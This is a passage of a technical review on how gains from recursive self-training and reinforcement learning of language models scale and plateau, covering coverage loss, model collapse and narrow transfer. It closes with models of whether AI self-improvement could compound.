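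The full study behind this formula used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated. Khatri and colleagues measured progress on held-out problems similar to the training problems, so the forecasts apply to new problems of that kind but do not show how a model will do on a different type of task.

The formula separates how fast a recipe improves from its ceiling, and a comparison at a single budget can confuse the two. Suppose two recipes start at 20% with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of its gain in 5,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 70% but needs 20,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe leads by 52% to 45%. The slower one overtakes it after 55,000.

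Model size made the biggest difference in the study, according to the survey. A large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, overtook an 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. That comparison leaves out the larger model's original training, so the saving in total compute was smaller, if there was any. The survey also reports that training on mathematics and code together produced an S-curve for each subject.

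Many training runs stop long before the S-curve flattens, so some researchers use the straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an approximation to the S-curve. The table compares the two for a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and *B* = 1. The straight line is tangent to the S-curve at *C*mid.

| Compute | S-curve | Straight line |
|---:|---:|---:|
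| *C*mid | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 × *C*mid | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 4 × *C*mid | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| 10 × *C*mid | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 × *C*mid | 59.6% | 86.1% |

At twice the compute, the forecasts differ by less than a third of a point. Over about that range, Cheng and colleagues found forecasts highly reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but more variable for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Their results are good evidence that a developer can forecast the gains from doubling compute, but they don't show what happens after a tenfold increase, where the two formulas in the example differ by more than six points.

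### Which shape suits rounds?

In Meta's recursive distillation, a 14-billion-parameter model gained more in steps 20 to 30 than in the first 20 steps, then stopped improving. This looks much more like an S-curve, which can start slowly, than a saturating exponential, which makes its largest gains at the beginning.

The two shapes also approach the ceiling at very different speeds. Suppose a loop uses the same compute in every round and is halfway to its ceiling after ten rounds. After 100 rounds, an exponential would have 0.1% of the distance left, while an S-curve with *B* = 1 would still have 9%. Developers who assume an exponential could therefore stop a loop too early.

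SCOPE's rounds all had the same number of training steps, so its scores can be used to compare the shapes. Three curves fit them well:

- An exponential fitted to rounds 3 to 6 has a ceiling of 45.9.
- An S-curve with *B* = 1.5 stays within about 0.1 points of the score in every round and has a ceiling of 46.4.
- A power law, in which the gain from round *r* is proportional to *r*^(−1.55), follows the scores from round 2 onwards about as closely. Its ceiling is 49.

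After twelve rounds, the three forecasts would lie between 45.7 and 46.1. Chance could easily hide a 0.4-point difference, so doubling the length of the experiment would probably not show which curve is right. The developer's choice of curve hardly matters for the next few rounds. The ceiling is often the number people most want from a fitted curve, but it is the least reliable.

All three fits use scores that were already known. A fair test would be to finalize the formula after three or four rounds and publish its forecast before running the rest.

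### Do larger models gain more?

Song and colleagues reported in *Mind the Gap* that a version of the generation-verification gap grows with the compute used in *pretraining*, a model's first and longest stage of training. This suggests that larger models should benefit more from training on answers they have judged themselves.

In the newer loops, however, weaker models usually gained more points. SCOPE's three models started at 24.4, 30.7 and 37.7 and gained 10.4, 7.8 and 5.4 points over three rounds. They are similar in size, so this pattern relates to their starting ability. In UCoder, the average gain by the best round was about 8 points for the smallest model, 3 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models contain more programming knowledge than their usual output reflects, and that selecting answers by agreement brings it out.

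Stronger models gain fewer points partly because they have fewer mistakes left to correct. ReST-EM raised GSM8K scores by 11.1, 8.9 and 6.1 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Those gains were 31%, 39% and 38% of the mistakes each model had been making, so the larger models did slightly better by this measure. On MedQA the shares were 12%, 15% and 8%, so the largest model did worst. Whether larger models benefit more therefore depends on both the measure and the task.

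The stage of training may help explain the conflict with Song and colleagues' result. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of three versions of the same model, the one with only basic fine-tuning had the widest starting gap, and the one trained with reinforcement learning improved most slowly. Pretraining may open a gap that later training gradually narrows. If so, a large model already trained heavily on its own answers could have less to gain than a smaller one without this training. Testing this would require measuring models of several sizes at the same stages of training.

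None of these comparisons establishes a scaling law for model size. SCOPE, UCoder and *Better, Faster* each compared three models in their main multi-round experiments, too few to fit a curve and then test it on another size.

The S-curve for reinforcement learning is the best candidate for a scaling law, because it correctly predicted results well beyond the points used to fit it. However, it has been tested only on particular recipes and on problems similar to those used in training. The straight line has worked for increases of up to about twofold. The exponential curve for rounds of self-training describes how small models become more certain, but its forecasts of benchmark scores are only sometimes accurate. A developer planning a new loop can reasonably expect the gains to shrink, and should keep a separate test with known answers to find out when they stop.

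## Why do the gains stop, and why do some loops get worse?

A fitted curve can describe a plateau without explaining it. A verifier that accepts wrong answers can stall a loop or make the model worse, but loops that check every answer against an answer key also stall, and sometimes the model gets worse. The model may run out of problems it can solve, its output may become less varied, or what it learns may not carry over to other tasks.

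### Does training add new answers?

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model writes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it nevertheless teaches models to solve new problems. They compared models' coverage before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. If training lets a model solve new problems, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both get many attempts.

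In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, new problems | Coverage with 256 attempts, new problems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

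By the end, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on one attempt. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved about 43 more of the 821 problems than the final model did. The researchers found the same crossover on other mathematics tests, on programming and on questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion weights.

They also compared which problems each version could solve. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a different model solved 23 before training and 20 after, only one of which it hadn't solved before.

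Yue and colleagues inferred that training makes answers the model can already produce more likely, rather than adding new ones. This can raise the score on one attempt while lowering the score over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to 0.1%. The average score on one attempt rises from about 10% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the chance of solving A stays near 100%, but the chance of solving B falls from 92% to 23%.

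They also checked what probability the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The probabilities were similar to those it assigned to its own more likely answers. This supports the inference, but the check covered only two problems.

A model's coverage can grow, however. Yue and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and its coverage was well above its starting model's at every number of attempts. Because the solutions came from a stronger model, training did not depend on the small model finding them itself.

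AlphaZero improved without such help, but Yue and colleagues suggest that language models might not, because random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, whereas random play sometimes wins a board game. Reinforcement learning on language therefore needs a trained model to generate sensible answers, which keeps the search close to what the model already does.

Running out of solvable problems cannot explain the plateau in the table, though. The original model could solve 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, and training raised the one-attempt score to only 28%. All six reinforcement learning algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points between the two scores. Lucky guesses may account for some of that gap, but most of these runs probably stopped improving long before they had used up the solutions the model could find.

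### The guessing objection

Lucky guesses count towards coverage, so a model that gives many different answers can appear to solve more problems than one that gives only a few. Yue and colleagues tested this by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Of the six rarely solved questions they then checked, the original model had sound solutions to five and the trained model to four.

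The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, at least up to the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed. Guessing becomes a bigger problem as later studies use more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

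### Longer training

*ProRL*, published in 2025 by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, on a mixture that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. They also used several methods to keep its answers varied, such as limiting how far it moved from a reference model and periodically resetting that reference. They reported higher coverage on many tasks, including some that the original model had failed on every attempt. They argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and focused on subjects the starting models already knew well.

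In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the ProRL models with many more attempts per question, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the benchmark, and counted the questions each version solved at least once. Four of the researchers had also worked on *ProRL*, so they were partly checking their own result. They ran the same test on several larger models that other groups had trained.

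| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question at least once, and training changes nothing, the question will look newly solved a quarter of the time and newly lost a quarter of the time. Chance alone should therefore produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain the small difference in the last row, but not ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains.

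Results varied by task. In a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both it and the original model solved every question. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on one attempt, but the original model led by 40% to 30% after 1,024. The original also led on AIME 2024 after 8,192 attempts, by 93.3% to 83.3%, but this gap means little because it is only three questions, and with that many attempts guessing could solve almost any of them.

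*ProRL*'s claim that some problems become solvable therefore holds up, but the same training usually made a larger number unsolvable for the model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by proposing that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it again. The measurements so far give this little support. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage fell faster later in training. Wu and colleagues found the opposite order on two benchmarks, where coverage rose partway through training and then ended below its starting level.

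### Training on problems the model can already solve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain the fall differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and a model with that rate is virtually certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem, which they call *overtraining*, can't raise its coverage at 256, but it can still concentrate the model's answers on a few solutions.

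(The argument slightly overstates its case. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will produce a success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its coverage at 256 is only 72%, so training can still help it.)

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH training problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on one attempt at two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts (the share of problems solved at least once) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, problems that the model already solved on at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight.

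When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage at 256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, which presumably lets a group of eight failures push the model away from the approaches it has tried. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes will be due to luck, as in the ProRL comparison. They are still right in their main point that a fall in total coverage does not prove that the model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others.

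### Problems that no attempt solves

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail or all succeed. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when one model plants bugs in real software and another tries to fix them. The repair model made four attempts at each of 63 bugs. All four failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so the model could learn from only the remaining 13.

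A somewhat stronger model fixed 17 of those 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. The researchers briefly fine-tuned the repair model on the stronger model's successful fixes, then retested it on five bugs it had always failed to fix. It now fixed three of them on some attempts but not all, which made those three usable for reinforcement learning.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a loop. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then ran ordinary GRPO.

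Training with teacher solutions raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, whereas GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests were AIME competitions with 30 questions each, so the exact figure is uncertain. Surprisingly few teacher solutions were needed for this gain, but using them means that the loop was no longer pure self-training.

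By 2026, the two sides disagreed more about what counts as a new answer than about the data. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting model contains. In one sense this is almost true by definition, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. If training raised the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, that would count as making an existing answer likelier, although a user would call it a new ability.

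For recursive training, the practical meaning matters more, because a training round can use a solution only if it appears among the attempts. In that sense, reinforcement learning makes some new problems solvable, but with standard methods it usually makes at least as many others unsolvable. The clearest net gains have come from concentrating on unsolved problems or bringing in outside solutions. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights, so the balance could differ in the much larger models that companies train privately.

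### Model collapse

Variety can disappear even without a reward that favours some answers over others. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described *model collapse*. When each model trains on the previous model's unfiltered output, rare material disappears first, and later models drift away from the original data.

A bell curve shows how this happens. Draw 100 samples from the curve, calculate their average and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve and repeat. The variance measures how widely values spread around the average. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the measured variance is too low, by 1% on average for 100 samples. After *r* rounds,

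expected variance = 0.99^*r* × original variance.

The expected variance is 90% of the original after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. A typical run keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias, but a typical run would still shrink to about 36% of the original variance. The centre of the curve also drifts, by around 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds. Nothing corrects this drift, because each round uses only the samples from the round before.

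The rarest values decline by the largest proportion. In the original curve, about one sample in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% and the centre stays put, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out. For a language model, the equivalents are obscure facts and unusual ways of solving a problem.

Larger samples slow this down. With a million samples per round, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% over 100 rounds. But rare items could still be lost. A fact that appears in one document in a million has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a million documents. If the next model is never trained on it, later models can't recover it from that model's output.

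Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on text generated by the previous one. The models' predictions got worse over the generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

### Keeping the original data

Developers have little reason to throw away their original data, and keeping it limits the loss of variance in the bell-curve example. Suppose the first round fits a curve to 100 samples from the original, and each later round adds 100 samples from the latest fitted curve and refits to the whole pool. In round *r*, the latest samples make up only 1/*r* of the pool, and the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(100*r*²). That is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below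 about 98.4% of the original, however many rounds are run.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024. The error grew with the number of rounds when each round's data replaced the last, but stayed below a fixed limit when the data accumulated. That limit contains the same sum as the bell-curve example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which equals π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with language models, and with models that generate images and molecules, agreed with the theory.

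This is good evidence that collapse is avoidable. Avoiding it this way requires the developer to keep the original data, and training takes more compute each round as the pool grows. Limiting the error prevents decline but gives no reason to expect improvement.

Generated data can also disrupt a scaling law before any dramatic collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect. In a simplified version of its argument, the *i*-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/*i*². A model knows a fact if it has seen it at least once, and its error is the chance that the next fact it needs is unseen. The table compares training on real data with training on the output of a model that itself learned from 10,000 real samples.

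| Training samples | Error with real data | Error with generated data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.89% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.69% |

Using a hundred times as many real samples cuts the error to a tenth, but with generated samples the error levels off at 0.69%, because the facts the first model never learned are missing from its samples. A developer relying on a power law fitted to real data would greatly overestimate the value of a million generated samples.

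### What an accurate filter changes

These results concern unfiltered output, whereas most self-training loops check the answers before training on them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and each new model reproduces the proportions of right and wrong answers in 100 samples from the previous one. Without a filter, the share of right answers drifts randomly until it reaches 100% or 0%. It has a 60% chance of ending at 100%, so the average result is no better than the start. If an accurate verifier removes the wrong answers, only right answers remain after the first round. In each round, the verifier adds information that the samples lack.

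However, checking correctness does not preserve the variety of correct solutions. If a model solves a problem by one method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time, eight correct solutions will all use the common method 43% of the time. Training on those eight makes the rarer method less likely, so it is more likely to be missing from the next round too. The loss does not reduce accuracy on that problem, but it makes the model less likely to solve a harder one that requires the rarer method. This is a plausible reason why coverage falls even when an answer key checks every solution.

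A model's final answers can converge without the usual warning sign, which is that its choice of tokens becomes more predictable. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models chose tokens less predictably even as their final answers converged. Making the output more random does not fully restore the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the original model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

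Learning from a wider set of solutions can preserve more variety. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics dataset, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning kept or raised coverage at 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On the Minerva mathematics test, reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning solved 66.9% and reinforcement learning 55.2%.

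### How far the learning carries over

A loop can also keep improving a model on its training tasks without making it much better at anything else. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, studied this with logic puzzles in which the model must work out from people's statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Puzzles with more people are harder, so the researchers could train on puzzles with two or three people and test on ones with up to eight.

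Each model, from Google's Gemma 3 family, wrote eight answers to a puzzle and checked each answer 16 times. In the standard setting, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of the checks marked it right, and wrong if at least 60% marked it wrong. The researchers discarded the rest, then trained the model to prefer the answers it had judged right. For comparison, they ran the same training with an answer key. The table gives results for the model with 4 billion weights.

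| Training on puzzles with 2–3 people | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own judgement | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds, own judgement | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round of each, answer key second | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

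Some of the learning carried over to larger puzzles, since the score on puzzles with four or five people rose by more points than the score on the sizes used in training. But even after three rounds, the model solved fewer than one in five of the largest puzzles. When one round of self-judgement was followed by a round with the answer key, it solved 30% of them, with the same small training puzzles. The lower score was therefore partly due to poor labelling, not just limited transfer from small puzzles to large ones.

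The gain depended heavily on model size. One round raised the 4-billion-weight model's overall score by 9.7 points and the 12-billion-weight model's by 3.6. The 1-billion-weight model gained only 0.6 points, from 7.8% to 8.4%, with the best of four approval thresholds, and the other three lowered its score.

According to Qi and colleagues, the small model failed mainly because it rejected right answers. In a test with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 16 right ones and 15 wrong ones before training, so it barely distinguished between them. The 4-billion-weight model began only slightly better, accepting 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones. After one round of training, the larger model accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, while the small model accepted 18 and 11. Learning to solve the puzzles seems to have also made the larger model a much better judge of answers.

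In a more elaborate method, the largest model criticised and revised its own answers. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for one round with the answer key, so self-training does not always fall far behind outside supervision.

They also report that the 4-billion-weight model's coverage with 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% before training to 78.8% after three rounds. They conclude that training sharpened existing abilities. That may be right, but this measurement is weak evidence for it, because a puzzle with *n* people has 2^*n* possible answers, and 32 random guesses per puzzle would score about 60% on this test.

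Transfer to other subjects was much weaker. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model on a general collection of reasoning problems, its score rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.2 points on the logic puzzles, and fell by 0.2 on GSM8K. More generated data did not reliably help, as gains flattened beyond 20,000 training pairs and scores on two of the benchmarks fell at 40,000.

Liang and colleagues found a similar limit in software repair. Their full method trains a bug-planting model and a repair model together, while a separate, fixed teacher provides examples where the repair model fails. They started from 101 real software issues and tested on SWE-bench Pro, which resembles the training, and TerminalBench, which covers other command-line work. By the second round, SWE-bench Pro scores had risen from 27.7% to 31.7% and TerminalBench scores from 11.0% to 17.2%, so the early training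 carried over well. A comparable self-play method without the teacher reached only 29.1% and 13.1%.

They then ran the loop for longer with more source issues, stopping when results on a separate development set levelled off.

| Source issues | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

Training on ten times as many issues added 1.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, the familiar kind of task, but the TerminalBench score dropped, possibly by chance. In the main experiment, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was about 2 points on TerminalBench and about 1 point on SWE-bench Pro. The results fit the idea that more of the same training data brings narrower benefits, but they do not establish it.

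### Telling the causes apart

A score on one familiar test cannot separate these causes. Measuring coverage over many attempts and testing the model on a different kind of task can help, as long as the answers are hard to guess.

| What is going wrong | One attempt, familiar tasks | Coverage, familiar tasks | Other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more solvable problems | Levels off close to coverage | Hardly changes | Usually level off too |
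| Loss of variety | May keep rising | Falls | May fall |
| Narrow transfer | Keeps rising | May hold steady or rise | Stay flat or fall |

Trying a remedy is a second way to identify the cause. If the model has run out of solvable problems, a few outside solutions to the ones it always fails should restart progress, as they did for Cai and colleagues. If it has lost variety, an earlier version should still solve problems that the current one no longer can. If transfer looks narrow, repeating the training on the same problems with an answer key can test whether the verifier is limiting it. If the learning then transfers more broadly, the verifier was at least partly responsible.

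More than one cause can affect the same run. In Yue and colleagues' first 150 steps, the one-attempt score on new problems rose by 15 points while coverage stayed almost the same, so training mostly made existing answers more likely. Over the next 300 steps, the score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, a sign of narrow learning even within one subject. Coverage on the new problems also fell by more than 4 points during those steps, which suggests a loss of variety. Measuring that fall took about 210,000 answers for each version of the model. A developer who tracked only the one-attempt scores would have missed it, because those scores rose at every check.

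## Could each round make the next one larger?

Gains from self-training have so far shrunk from round to round, and for a loop to take off they would have to grow. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale and each later round adds *g* times as much as the one before. The total gain after *n* rounds is

10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*^(*n*−1)).

If *g* is below 1, the total approaches a limit of 10/(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the limit is 20. At *g* = 1, every round adds another 10 points. With *g* = 1.1, the tenth round adds 24 points and the fiftieth more than 1,000.

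Over many rounds, the ratio matters more than the size of the first gain. A loop that starts with a gain of 1 point and has *g* = 1.1 overtakes, in total gain, one that starts with 10 points and has *g* = 0.9 at round 25. A real loop's ratio would change over time, so a few rounds with *g* above 1 would not guarantee that it stays there.

### Choosing a scale

Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot show whether a loop is compounding. Suppose one round raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 99% and the next raises it to 99.9%. The gains are 9 points and 0.9 points, so *g* is 0.1. But the average number of answers per mistake goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. On that scale the gains are 90 and 900, and *g* is 10.

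The scale must have no ceiling, but that doesn't remove the ambiguity. On a logarithmic scale, the same two rounds are equal steps and *g* is 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning, so the programs have improved exponentially by that measure.

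Training efficiency is a better measure than accuracy because it has a direct practical meaning. If it doubles, a developer can reach the same performance with half the training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The length of task a model can complete, or its time horizon, also has no ceiling. Ord warns, though, that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, and the model could still lack other abilities.

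### When AI also improves the recipe

An AI system could raise the ceiling of a self-training loop by improving the training method, the data or the surrounding software. Each round could then make the next one larger, but only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding further improvements slows it down.

A standard way to model this is the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

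where *A* is a measure of AI capability or efficiency, *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* describes how the pace of improvement depends on the level already reached. Solving it shows that each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | First four doublings (years) | What happens |
|---:|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Growth continues but is slower than exponential |
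| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Growth is exponential |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | *A* becomes infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | *A* becomes infinite after 2 years |

The infinities come from applying the gain-ratio arithmetic to time. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to get that far. An equation of this kind could still accurately describe part of the rise, before the system reaches some limit.

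To estimate *r*, researchers often start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so sustaining exponential progress requires a growing number of researchers.

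AI changes this if it can do the research itself. A model that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so the AI workforce is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation, with compute held constant, gives *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

For example, let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. When *A* doubles, the larger AI workforce raises the growth rate by 52%, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by 24%, so growth is about 15% faster overall. With β = 0.8, the difficulty lowers the rate by 43%, and growth is 13% slower overall. Whether growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on small differences in λ and β, which are hard to measure.

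Ord points out that in this version the amount of AI labour grows, but the AI systems don't become more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since they could also do research on making themselves more intelligent.

### The time a trip round the loop takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time*. If it never falls below three months, there are at most four cycles a year. Each cycle makes a finite improvement, so *A* stays finite however large the improvements become.

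Infinite growth in finite time would require the trips to shorten towards zero quickly enough. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and *A* never becomes infinite. Ord proves that the trip times must have a finite sum and *A* must grow without limit for infinite growth to occur in finite time.

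He therefore expects an intelligence explosion to more usually take the form of growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Even the continuous equation allows this in a narrow range of cases, such as when the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A*.

Generation times range from decades for a new chip-making technology, through months for pretraining, to seconds for the software around a model. Ord argues that the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He thinks a fixed model that repeatedly redesigns the software around it might make some progress but would be very unlikely to take off. This is a judgement rather than a proof, but it fits the plateaus that fixed models reach with other uses of extra compute.

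He finds it plausible that AI will first shorten the loop, which would speed up growth. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a faster exponential and later level off. That exponential could still be dramatic. If each trip around the loop improves efficiency by 20%, and the time per trip falls from six months to one, efficiency would multiply by almost 9 each year instead of by 1.44.

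The counterpart of *g* in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) is a *reproduction number*, similar to the one used for epidemics. It is the extra research productivity from a small improvement in AI, after losses in testing and development, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle.

In his basic model, a developer that hires more people and buys more chips makes faster progress without changing the reproduction number, so the speed of progress is not evidence for or against compounding. The length of the cycle also limits how fast a lead can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 per year (1.5²), however fast the research moves within each cycle. Burtsev also shows that developers who learn from each other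 can have a reproduction number above 1 as a group even when none of them does alone.

### A rough calculation

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the loop. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI makes progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their main calculation, this requires the product of three links to exceed 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

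| Link in the loop | Value | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms | 1 | Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year |
| More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models | 6.5 | The slope of ECI scores against training compute |
| More capable models add to research effort | Must exceed 0.15 | 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) |

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

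To estimate the actual figure, the researchers used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. They assumed roughly no benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. They concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

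The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. It measures engineers' productivity, but research also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and compute each count for half of research effort, a fourfold increase in labour only doubles the effort, and the estimate falls to about 4% per point.

The threshold would be lower if algorithms are improving faster than assumed. Published estimates vary widely, and one that the paper cites puts the gain at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may have grown faster recently too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean less progress for each unit of effort,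 which would raise the threshold again.

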